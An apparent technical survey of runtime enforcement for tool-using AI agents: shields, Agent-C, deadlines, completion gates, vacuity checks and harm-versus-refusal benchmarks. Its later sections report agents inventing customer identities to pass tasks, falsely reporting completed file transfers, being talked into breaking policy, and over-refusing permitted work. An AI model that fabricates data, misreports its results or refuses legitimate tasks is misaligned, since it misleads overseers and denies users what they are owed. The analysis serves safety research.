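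Most of an AI agent's tool calls are like that email. In the example above, the agent may be unable to write its reply until the refund has gone through, because it needs the payment tool's reference number. The enforcer holds the refund until it sees the reply, so in that case neither happens, even though the run would have complied without the enforcer.

If the enforcer makes up a successful result, the agent might promise the customer money that the payment tool later fails to pay. The enforcer could instead let the agent work on a copy of the shop's database and apply the changes at the end. That works for the shop's own records but not for a bank or a customer, who can respond only to something that has happened. Delay can also change what an action does, for example if the price of a flight rises while the booking is in the buffer.

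The reply rule, G (req → F reply), is a recurrence property, but its requests come from customers, so the enforcer cannot hold them back until the agent answers. The enforcer could insert a standard reply whenever the agent tries to close a case with a request still open. The run would then satisfy the formula, even if the standard reply does not answer the question.

### Looking ahead with a model of the environment

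These enforcers use the rule and the run so far, but have no information about what the tools and the customer may do next. An enforcer with a model of this environment can plan ahead by solving a game. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the environment determines the result. A strategy specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The enforcer searches for a strategy under which the requirement holds for every result the model allows.

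Suppose the refund agent can pay by card or by bank transfer. Either tool may time out, leaving it unclear whether the money was sent. The agent can look up a card payment but not a transfer. It can also wait in any state, which changes nothing.

| State | Agent's action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| unpaid | pay by card | paid, card unclear |
| unpaid | pay by transfer | paid, transfer unclear |
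| card unclear | look up the payment | paid, unpaid |
| card unclear | pay again | paid, paid twice |
| transfer unclear | pay again | paid, paid twice |
| paid | close the case | closed |

The safety requirement is never to pay twice. To solve this game, we start with a set of lost states containing only "paid twice". We add any state in which every action could lead to a state already in the set, and repeat until the set stops growing. No state is added here, because the agent can always wait. The enforcer then forbids every action that could lead to a lost state, so it forbids paying again in either unclear state. If the agent could not wait after an unclear transfer, the resulting state would be lost too, and the enforcer would have to forbid transfers from the start.

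Researchers call such an enforcer a shield. It leaves the agent free to choose among the remaining actions. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that shielding can work even if the agent observes only part of the state.

Now we add the goal that the case must eventually close. This time we start with a set of winning states that contains only "closed", and repeatedly add any state with an action whose possible results all lie in the set. This adds "paid", and then the set stops growing. "Unpaid" is not added because a card payment may time out, the lookup may show that no money has moved, and this may repeat forever.

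The agent can win only if we restrict the environment's moves, so we assume that if the agent keeps trying to pay by card, one payment eventually goes through. The agent can then reach "closed" by paying by card and looking up the payment after each timeout. If a transfer's outcome is unclear, the agent must still either wait forever or risk paying twice. The enforcer therefore forbids transfers, which the shield for safety alone had allowed.

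An agent kept in winning states may still never reach the goal, because it could wait forever in the state "paid". At some point the enforcer must allow only actions that bring the agent closer to the goal, or take such an action itself. A ranking function can measure that progress, as it does in a proof of liveness.

Synthesis automatically constructs a strategy from a formula and a model. It works for every LTL requirement and every finite model, although in the worst case it takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For AI agents, building an accurate model is the greater difficulty. If a card payment can still go through a day after a lookup has shown it as unpaid, the strategy above can pay a customer twice. Customers are harder to model than a payment tool, which has few possible results, because nobody can list everything a customer might write.

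### Agent-C

Dantas and colleagues conclude from their review that run-time enforcement is the most mature way to keep agents safe, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues introduced in December 2025, applies its rules to the whole history of a run.

Like Soteria's monitor, Agent-C checks each tool call before the tool runs. Developers write rules with predicates such as Before and After. A rule can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the data the tools store. For example, a rule can allow refunds only to the payment method used for the order or to a gift card. Agent-C checks this by looking up the order's payment method.

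Agent-C translates the rules, the log and the proposed call into logical formulas, then uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation would produce a finished run that complies with the rules. If the solver finds none, Agent-C rejects the call. During the run, it therefore enforces the safety closure of the rules.

The run continues after a rejected call. If the developers have access to the model's token probabilities, Agent-C discards the rejected part of the output and regenerates it. Otherwise, it prompts the model again from the start. If repeated attempts fail, it records an error message, which the model receives before its next step.

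Rules that require a follow-up get weaker protection. Suppose an agent that opens a file must later close it. No single call can break this rule, so Agent-C lets the run continue. When the model tries to end the run, Agent-C checks whether the log complies, and if the file is still open, it ends the run with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the log free of bad prefixes and that every run that ends without the marker complies, but they don't prove that the agent will close the file.

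With Agent-C, every model reached 100% conformance on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-Bench. The table compares utility, the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
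| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The perfect conformance was expected from the proof, so the utility figures are more informative. Utility rose in all six comparisons, even though blocking can leave tasks unfinished. The gains were largest for Qwen3-32B, which broke the most rules without a guard. They were small for the stronger models, and the 1.5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks is about the size of the reported margin of error. Agent-C did not beat every other guard on utility. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, a rule-based system called AgentSpec reached 38.7%, though its conformance was only 79.3%.

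Kamath and colleagues added 17 hostile tasks in each domain, in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail tasks and 11.8% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request in either domain. The checks slowed the agent on ordinary tasks, where Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

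### Authorizing an agent's own subgoals

An agent on a long task may set itself subgoals, revise them and delegate them to other agents. Zhu and Wang (October 2026) observe that checking each tool call can't establish whether the changed plan still serves the task the user approved. In their example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release may select an unreviewed version and may send customers' traffic to the selected version, but it must record a review in between. Each action is on the permitted list. A checker that keeps no record of earlier actions would have to treat sending the traffic the same way whether or not the review had taken place.

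The system starts from a contract that the user, or a trusted service, approves. The contract lists forbidden states, resource limits, conditions that must hold at the end, and permitted sequences of actions. Before a new subgoal takes effect, the agent must submit a structured description of it and evidence that it allows no continuations beyond those already authorized. The system ignores free-form explanations. It rechecks every action with outside effects just before carrying it out, and suspends the run if the policy or the relevant data has changed in the meantime.

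Zhu and Wang prove a property they call prefix safety, which means that everything the agent has done, and everything the active subgoal still allows, stays within the contract's permitted sequences and avoids its forbidden states. The proof assumes that all protected actions pass through the system and that the system's model describes their effects correctly.

They state that the agent need not find a plan or terminate. Their second theorem is that if the agent closes the task under the system's rules, the required final conditions hold. This guarantee resembles partial correctness, because an agent that never closes the task satisfies it. The system blocks an action whenever the evidence is incomplete, so an attacker may be able to stall the task.

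Zhu and Wang evaluated the system on 96 constructed cases in small, finite domains. In 48 cases the plan drifted from the approved task, and the other 48 were harmless counterparts. The system prevented every forbidden state and completed all the harmless cases. Zhu and Wang also tested a simpler enforcer that had access to the full history of actions and the permitted sequences. It blocked every bad prefix it could recognize, but in 11 cases it allowed all the actions because the violation involved resource limits, outdated information or the merging of subgoals, none of which appeared in the sequences it checked.

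## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

An unfinished log can never show that the agent has broken the reply rule, and an enforcer that only blocks actions can't make the agent reply. A deadline solves the first problem. An "eventually" requirement with a limit on steps or time is called bounded liveness, although most such requirements are not strictly liveness properties.

The formula F≤k done expresses the requirement "the case closes within k steps". It is true when done holds at position 0 or at one of the next k positions. The formula is shorthand for nested X operators, so F≤2 done stands for done ∨ X (done ∨ X done). The first k + 1 states of a run determine whether it satisfies the requirement. Every violating run therefore has a bad prefix and every satisfying run has a good one, so F≤k done is both a safety property and a guarantee property.

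Adding a deadline to the reply rule gives G (req → F≤k reply), which is a safety property, like the earlier example of a reply within 10 steps. It isn't a guarantee property, because another request may always arrive. Any run that satisfies the deadline version also satisfies the original reply rule.

A monitor for this rule needs only a counter. When a request arrives and no earlier one is waiting, the monitor sets the counter to k. Each later step without a reply lowers it by one, and a reply switches it off. If it reaches zero, the agent has missed the deadline. Here is the monitor with k = 3:

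| Position | Event | Counter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | req | 3 | Unmet so far |
| 1 | auth | 2 | Unmet so far |
| 2 | refund | 1 | Unmet so far |
| 3 | reply | off | Met so far |
| 4 | req | 3 | Unmet so far |
| 5 | auth | 2 | Unmet so far |
| 6 | req | 1 | Unmet so far |
| 7 | refund | 0 | Violated |
| 8 | reply | – | Violated |

The request at position 6 doesn't restart the counter, because the older request has the earlier deadline and one reply answers both. The reply at position 8 is in time for the later request but one step too late for the earlier one. The monitor needs k + 2 states: "off", "violated" and one for each counter value. If every request must get its own reply, the monitor needs a separate counter for each open request.

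Treating a deadline in seconds as a safety property requires assuming that time keeps advancing. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without that condition, an agent could take infinitely many steps within 29 seconds and never reply. This run violates a 30-second deadline, but after any finite part of it a reply could still arrive in time, so it has no bad prefix. If we exclude runs in which the clock never reaches 30 seconds, the deadline is a safety property.

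### No finishing with a follow-up pending

Another way to turn the reply rule into a safety property needs no clock. As in the policy on open incident tickets, the shop can forbid the agent to close a case while a request is unanswered:

G (req → (¬done W reply))

The log req, auth, done is a bad prefix for this rule. An enforcer can prevent the breach, because closing the case is the agent's own action and the enforcer can block it. We call this completion gating.

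The gate doesn't make the agent finish, so the shop still needs the requirement F done. If no request arrives after the case closes, the gate and F done together guarantee a reply to every request, however many there are.

The shop can also keep the gate and put a deadline on closing the case, F≤k done. Together, these requirements form a safety property, and every run that satisfies it contains all the replies by step k. The designer then needs only one deadline, even if the agent has many kinds of follow-up.

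### What a deadline costs

The reply rule doesn't specify whether k should be 3 or 300, so the choice of k is a new requirement that someone has to justify. An experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on that choice. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) had agents built on seven models work with a live storage service spread over several sites. In one task, the agent had 30 seconds to copy a file to a given site and confirm that it had arrived. A program outside the agent's session checked every three seconds whether the site held the right number of bytes.

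The program kept checking after the deadline, so the researchers could score the same 56 runs against other deadlines:

| Deadline in seconds | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that missed it | 56 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Of these, runs in which the file arrived later | 37 | 22 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In 19 runs the file never arrived during the observation period, because the agent had not started a transfer or had chosen the wrong target. Whether the other failed runs count as failures depends on the deadline.

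Once the agent misses a deadline, it has broken the rule whatever it does next, so a late reply counts the same as no reply. A shop that still wants the late reply should keep the original rule, which requires the agent to reply eventually, alongside the deadline.

A slow tool can also cause a breach that is not the agent's fault. In another 56 runs, Orzechowski and colleagues delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so no agent could meet the deadline. They then used a program to try to identify the cause from the agent's calls and the state of the service. Of the 55 runs they could score, 37 contained a valid call, and the program correctly attributed the breach to the service in all of them. In the other 18, the agent never made a valid call, so there was no evidence of the delay. Contracts like those of Xiao and colleagues can include the tool's speed as an assumption, so that the agent isn't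 held to the deadline when the tool is slow.

Some deadlines come from the tools themselves, such as download links and login tokens that expire. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, tested 38 models on 33 tasks involving such links and tokens. As of May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. Some failures had causes other than timing, because most tasks also required the agent to pass on a link or token without changing a character.

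A deadline can conflict with another safety rule before the agent breaks either. Suppose the agent performs one action per step, must pay a refund within three steps of a request, and must check the customer's identity first. If it uses the first two steps to look up orders, it has one step left for two actions. The log is already a bad prefix for the combined rules, but separate monitors would report nothing until the next step. An enforcer that checks each rule separately would then block the refund because the identity check is missing, and the agent would miss the deadline.

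A limit of k steps has the same weakness as the operator X. If the shop starts to log each tool result as a separate entry, the same k allows fewer actions. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary winning in omega-regular games*, count independence from such details among the main strengths of unbounded liveness.

### A limit that nobody fixes in advance

Designers often want a limit but cannot name one. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007), in *From liveness to promptness*, note that the right limit k may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change when the system does. They add an operator Fₚ, "promptly eventually", to LTL. A system satisfies a formula of this logic, prompt LTL, if there is some k such that all of its runs satisfy the formula with F≤k in place of Fₚ.

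This is stronger than ordinary "eventually". For example, suppose an agent pays at most one refund but may pay it at any step. All its runs satisfy F G ¬refund, but no single k limits the wait in all of them, because the agent may pay the refund after step k. Kupferman and colleagues use a three-state system of the same kind.

If a system with n states satisfies F done or the reply rule without any fairness assumption, no wait can last more than n steps. A longer wait would visit some state twice, and the system could then repeat that stretch forever. This argument fails under a fairness assumption. For example, the refund workflow eventually closes every case if the payment is weakly fair, but the payment tool may time out any number of times first. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) considers prompt requirements only under bounded fairness,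 since unlimited scheduling delays generally rule out promptness.

Kupferman and colleagues show that checking a system against a prompt LTL formula, or constructing a system from one, is no harder in the worst case than for LTL. For construction, they let the system colour each step green or red. The colour must change infinitely often, and every promptly awaited event must come within two blocks, where a block is a run of steps of one colour. These rules alone don't limit the length of a block. But if a controller with n states chooses the colours, a block of more than n + 1 steps would repeat a state, and the controller could then keep the same colour forever, which the rules forbid. Every wait is therefore at most 2n + 2 steps.

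A weaker requirement, the *finitary* version of the reply rule, lets the limit differ from run to run. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (2009), also by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, defines it to mean that each run has some unknown number b such that every request in the run gets a response within b steps. This excludes a run in which the agent answers the first request after one step, the second after two, the third after three, and so on, even though that run satisfies the original reply rule, because the waits grow without limit.

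For each fixed b this is a safety property. The finitary rule is the union of these properties over all b, so it is a persistence property, though no LTL formula expresses it. It is also a liveness property, because after any log the agent can answer every request immediately from then on. But the waits could also start to grow without bound after any log, so a monitor never reaches a verdict. The unknown limit is useful in proofs but doesn't help an auditor.

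Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, apply the idea to assumptions about scheduling. Finitary weak fairness requires each run to have some unknown limit on how many times in a row the scheduler postpones an action that stays possible. They argue that this loses little, since every fair finite-state scheduler has such a limit. A finite-state program satisfies the same temporal-logic requirements under finitary weak fairness as under ordinary weak fairness.

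Proofs become simpler, however. In the refund workflow, a timeout left the rank unchanged, so we needed a separate fairness argument to prove that the case closes. If the payment tool times out at most b times in a row, for some unknown b, we can use Alur and Henzinger's method and add a counter that starts at b and falls with each timeout. The rank at the pay stage becomes 2 plus the counter, and the ranks at the ask stage rise by b. Every step before closing, including a timeout, now lowers the rank, so the case closes within 5 + b steps.

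The assumption doesn't hold for a tool that fails at random, because over an endless series of payments it will almost certainly exceed any limit on consecutive timeouts.

### A fallback action

A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but to guarantee the deadline, an enforcer needs an action of its own that also satisfies the rule, such as handing the case to a human:

G (req → F≤k (reply ∨ handover))

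When the counter is 1 and the agent's next proposal isn't a reply, the enforcer hands the case over. This works only if a handover is always possible.

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead prompts the agent for the missing action. Because no finite prefix can show that an open-ended response rule has been violated, ContrAgent also supports the strictest deadline, G (trigger → X response). When the trigger occurs, ContrAgent prompts the agent to call the required tool next and rejects any other proposal.

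Rejected proposals don't enter the log, so an agent that keeps proposing something else never reaches the next position. The contract then fails only when the session ends. ContrAgent can measure the time since an event, but clock time isn't part of its formal model.

In a test on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, ContrAgent's blocking raised the share of forbidden tasks that an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refused from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted tasks barely changed, falling from 91% to 90%. Using a second language model to judge each call also raised correct refusals to 98%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 24%. In the healthcare tasks, ContrAgent lowered success from 90% to 83%. The agent was told why it had been blocked and could have tried again, but didn't.

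*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds the fallback into the contract. An agent must submit a machine-checkable proof with each tool call. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof shows that the call keeps every clause of the contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros, and the contract expires after 30 days.

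Ciliberto and colleagues exclude liveness from their guarantees, so they don't promise that the agent will make progress or that a payment will succeed. They allow a deadline d as a clause, because "while the contract is ongoing, the time is at most d" is a safety property. The Airlock can satisfy this clause without the agent's help. Between calls, it checks whether waiting any longer could leave too little time, and if so, it ends the contract and refunds the fee. Under a completion gate, the agency gets the fee only if its agent proves that the hotel has confirmed all three nights and the visa has been granted.

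They prove that, under stated assumptions about the Airlock and the tools, either the payment or the refund starts by the deadline, whatever the agent does. The deadline applies to closing the contract, not to arranging the trip, so if the agent does nothing for 30 days, the clause is still satisfied even though the family has no trip.

The clause also prevents the agent from calling any tool whose description gives no limit on its running time, because each proof must show that the deadline cannot pass during the call.

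### Who decides whether the deadline was met

A deadline or a completion gate needs reliable evidence that the required event has happened. Orzechowski and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether it had with the result from their outside program. They tested copying files and also deleting a file from every site, and 16 of the 56 deletion runs missed the deadline.

| Basis for accepting the task as done | Copying: accepted, of 23 missed | Copying: not accepted, of 33 met | Copying with the 35-second delay: accepted, of 56 missed | Deletion: accepted, of 16 missed |
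|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed call or health alarm | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A language model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Most of the false reports came after the agent had tried at least once to read the result, including 20 of the 21 in the copying runs without the delay. Some agents took the successful start of a transfer for its completion, and others read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. The transcript judge made very few false acceptances because it accepted very few runs. In the deletion task, it accepted none of the 40 runs that had met the deadline.

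The researchers then accepted an agent's report only after their program had observed the required state. If the agent missed the deadline, the system called it again with the correct target, waited longer, or did both, for at most three rounds and about two minutes. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with the delay, 109 ended with an accepted report and the other three ended as "unverified". All 50 deletion runs ended with an accepted report. Later observations contradicted none of the accepted reports.

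An accepted run could still have missed the original deadline. On the first attempt, 29 of 56 copying runs missed it without the delay, and all 56 missed it with the delay. Each of these misses stays in the record as a violation. The system therefore enforces the gate, with "unverified" as the fallback, but it cannot enforce the 30-second limit. It also guarantees only what the program checks, and a file with the right number of bytes can still have the wrong contents.

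In a separate comparison, giving the agents the exact target and deadline and telling them to keep checking reduced missed deadlines from 23 to 8 of 56. The agents still reported completion in six of those eight cases.

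## Safety requirements that an inactive or refusing agent satisfies

The travel agency's agent could do nothing for 30 days and still meet its deadline for closing the contract. Manna and Pnueli describe the classic case of this problem, in which a mutual-exclusion algorithm controls access to a critical section, code that only one process may execute at a time. If the specification requires only that two processes are never in the critical section together, an algorithm that never lets any process in satisfies it. The specification also needs the liveness property that every process that requests entry eventually enters.

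They see this as a risk of writing a specification as a list of separate properties. Such a list leaves the designer free to choose how to build the system, but nothing in it shows that a property is missing.

### When idling is permitted

A step is idle if the agent takes no action in it, even if a request or a stop order arrives. Suppose that some run satisfies a safety requirement, and that an idle step never turns a prefix that isn't bad into a bad one. Then an agent that always idles satisfies the requirement. The empty prefix isn't bad, since some run satisfies the requirement, and idle steps never make it bad, so the agent's run has no bad prefix. An agent that has complied so far can also stop acting at any point without violating the requirement. If every safety requirement on a list meets both conditions, an agent that always idles satisfies the whole list.

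The identity rule, the tool allow-list and the payment limit all meet the condition, so an enforcer can guarantee them just by blocking, which replaces an action with an idle step.

Adding a liveness property excludes the idle agent only if the property requires the agent to act. For example, the idle agent satisfies the liveness property F G ¬refund ("refunds eventually stop"). F done excludes the idle agent, and so does the reply rule once a request arrives.

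An inactive agent violates safety requirements that set a deadline for action. Under "reply within 10 steps", the tenth idle step after a request completes a bad prefix. An inactive agent can also violate a safety requirement when inaction causes the harm. For example, if an agent has to delete old files before a server's disk fills up, the requirement G ¬full (the disk is never full) is a safety property, and an agent that idles for long enough will violate it.

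Inaction can also become harmful partway through a run. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some models cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the customer without a flight. Stopping before the cancellation would have been harmless. Similarly, an agent that stops after using a secret key leaves a required follow-up undone.

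### Two ways for a rule to hold emptily

An agent that refuses everything is harder to exclude than an idle one. If the refund agent answers every request with "no" and closes the case, it satisfies the identity rule, the reply rule and F done, but no customer ever gets a refund.

The identity rule, written as G (refund → O auth), holds in any run without refunds. A set of logs might contain no refunds because every customer asked about delivery times, in which case the logs give no evidence of how the agent handles refunds. It might also contain none because many customers had valid claims and the agent refused them all. The formula is true in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only if the logs also record which claims were valid.

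A similar problem arises in model checking, where a requirement may hold only because of an error in the system or in the formula. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, notes that most model checkers give no evidence when a requirement holds. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs agents in loops, Beer and colleagues identified the problem in 2001 and gave an efficient test for it, and Kupferman and Vardi formalized it in 2003.

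*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the usual definition. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced by any other formula and the system would still satisfy the result. We don't have to try every replacement. In G (refund → O auth), making O auth harder to satisfy makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and the hardest replacement is "false":

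G (refund → false), which is equivalent to G ¬refund

If the system satisfies this too, it never pays a refund, and the identity rule holds vacuously. If it doesn't, the checker returns a run that contains a refund. Because the system satisfies the original rule, this run also contains an earlier check, so it is an example of the rule being applied. In the refund workflow, such a run consists of a successful check, a payment and a reply. If a programmer deleted the step in which the check succeeds, the workflow would still satisfy the identity rule and close every case, but the vacuity test would show that it can no longer pay anyone.

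We can test the other part, refund, by replacing it with "true". A system satisfies the resulting formula, G O auth, if it checks every customer's identity at the first step. The identity rule is then vacuous in the technical sense, but nothing is wrong, because the agent checks more often than the rule requires. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

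### A vacuity test for agents

*Bounded Loops* reports that no equivalent check exists for the hand-written tests used to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. For example, a test that accepts the work if no unit test fails also accepts it if no unit test ran.

The same substitution would work on recorded runs. Suppose 100 logs contain no breach of the identity rule, but three breach it when we replace O auth with "false". Then only those three runs contained a refund, and only they are evidence that the agent checks identities before paying. Counting the valid claims in the other 97 runs would show whether the agent had any reason to pay in them.

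An agent that issues a single authorized refund passes the model checker's test, even if it refuses a thousand other valid claims. For agents, counting how many times a rule applied is therefore more useful than checking whether it applied at all.

The logs should also record failed attempts. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they should have abstained, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. A log of completed transfers would show no breach.

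Testers can also run an idle agent through the whole test as a baseline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) did this for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. An agent that ended every conversation immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In many tasks the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the database should stay unchanged, as it does when the agent does nothing.

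The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven evaluations fell below the idle agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and o3 at 20%. These lower-scoring agents helped some customers, but they scored below the idle agent because they also failed tasks that it passes by doing nothing.

### The verifier-tax study

If blocking made agents give up, an enforcer would turn a harmful agent into an idle one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happened to task completion when a verifier checked each action of an agent on τ-bench. They ran 2,970 episodes with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

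- The agent acts without a verifier.
- A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks each action against general criteria.
- The verifier also has the shop's or airline's policy rules.

After a rejection, the agent could revise its action. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway.

The safe success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. The overall success rate also includes tasks that the agent completes while breaking one. The table gives percentages for the first and third designs.

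| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with policy | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. They describe this contrast as a gap between safety and capability.

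However, the verifier barely changed overall task success. The largest drop in the table, 3.4 points, is within the reported error. Safe success was already near zero without a verifier and rose slightly in three of the four rows. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Carrying out the third rejected attempt made little difference, because it happened in only 28 episodes and only one of them succeeded.

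The study does show that these models rarely recovered from a rejection and often succeeded by breaking the rules. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. It sometimes recovered. In one airline task, for example, the verifier blocked a flight change, and the agent then asked for identification and finished the task properly. The most common breach was inventing data. In one retail task without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe, 12345". The tool accepted this identity, and the task counted as a success.

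An audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. This is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate for the same model and domain, unless the verifier and the audit used different definitions of a breach.

The idle agent breaks no rules, so all its successes are safe. If the task sets match, its safe success rate would be 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks, higher than any rate in the study.

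Verification also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, which is part of the "tax" in the title.

In their August 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the verifier-tax claim as "Very Low", the lowest level on the GRADE scale for evidence, partly because the claim rests on a single study of one benchmark. The rating means that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. They word the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the study's results don't show a reduction. They also suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes, but the agents also invented identities when nothing blocked them. On the same benchmark, Agent-C roughly doubled the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed without breaking a rule, so enforcement doesn't inevitably lead to a low safe success rate.

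### Harm and refusal measured together

To find out whether an agent is safe only because it refuses, a test needs tasks the agent should carry out as well as tasks it shouldn't. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations, some with users who kept trying to talk the agent into breaking a policy. Here are the rates for five of the models, in percent.

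| Model | Prohibited action carried out | Permitted task completed | Over-refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 94 | 7 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 97 | 10 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 72 | 17 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 69 | 30 | 63.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58 | 61 | 33 | 50.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be safe partly because it refuses a lot, but most of the other models don't fit this pattern. Mistral Large 3 refused the most permitted tasks and also carried out the most prohibited actions, so over-refusal isn't simply a side effect of safety. The completion and over-refusal rates for Llama-3.3-70B add up to 107%, so the two categories must overlap or their rates must be calculated from different totals.

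Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failing tool, so that the model should act in one and abstain in the other. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they should abstain, so acting too readily was the bigger problem in this test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

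*SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks. It counted a run as "incapable", not safe, if the agent refused a task that could be done safely. Its figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate of harm, caused harm in about 47% of its runs, completed the task safely in 31%, justifiably refused in 8% and was incapable in 14%. The same model complied with only 32.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal in chat, so a model that refuses harmless questions can still do harm when it has tools.

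Earlier refusals can also make an agent refuse more. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by placing examples of refusals in the history before ordinary tasks. After 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from 0%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%.

### Ways of scoring both

Suppose a test consists of 50 matched pairs, each with a permitted and a prohibited task. One agent refuses all 100 tasks, and another carries out all 100. A third makes the right choice on 80% of each kind.

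| Score | Refuses everything | Does everything | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a breach | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Tasks with the right outcome | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Pairs with both outcomes right | 0% | 0% | 60–80% |
| Geometric mean of the two rates | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The useless agent ranks highest on the first score and gets half marks on the second, much as an idle agent earns credit on τ-bench whenever the right outcome is no change.

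Liu and colleagues use the third score, which requires an agent to get both halves of a pair right. An agent that acts with probability p without looking at the task does this with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 59.4%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks in which it should act but only 65.4% of those in which it should abstain, so the two models carry different risks despite their nearly equal scores.

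The combined scores that Asif and colleagues report match the fourth. For all 13 models, the score equals the geometric mean of the share of permitted tasks completed and the share of prohibited actions avoided. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 50%.

Some tests also score harm only over runs in which the agent acts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses such a score alongside separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless tasks. On that score alone, an agent would do well by refusing all but the easiest cases.

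A combined score cannot determine how many refused customers are as bad as one wrong payment. A shop that has decided this can apply its own weights, but only if the test reports the rates of refused customers and wrong payments separately.

### Writing refusal into the specification

Asif and colleagues call a refusal correct if the policy prohibits the action at that moment, and an over-refusal if the policy permits it. A refusal with the same wording can be either, because an approval may have expired since the customer first mentioned it. Liu and colleagues add cases in which nothing is prohibited but the agent lacks something it needs, such as an order number, a working tool or consistent records. In these cases, refusing and asking for clarification both count as correct. In other cases, the agent should use a safer method instead of refusing. For example, if a coding agent can fix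 a database either with a small change or by resetting it, Hu and colleagues expect it to make the small change.

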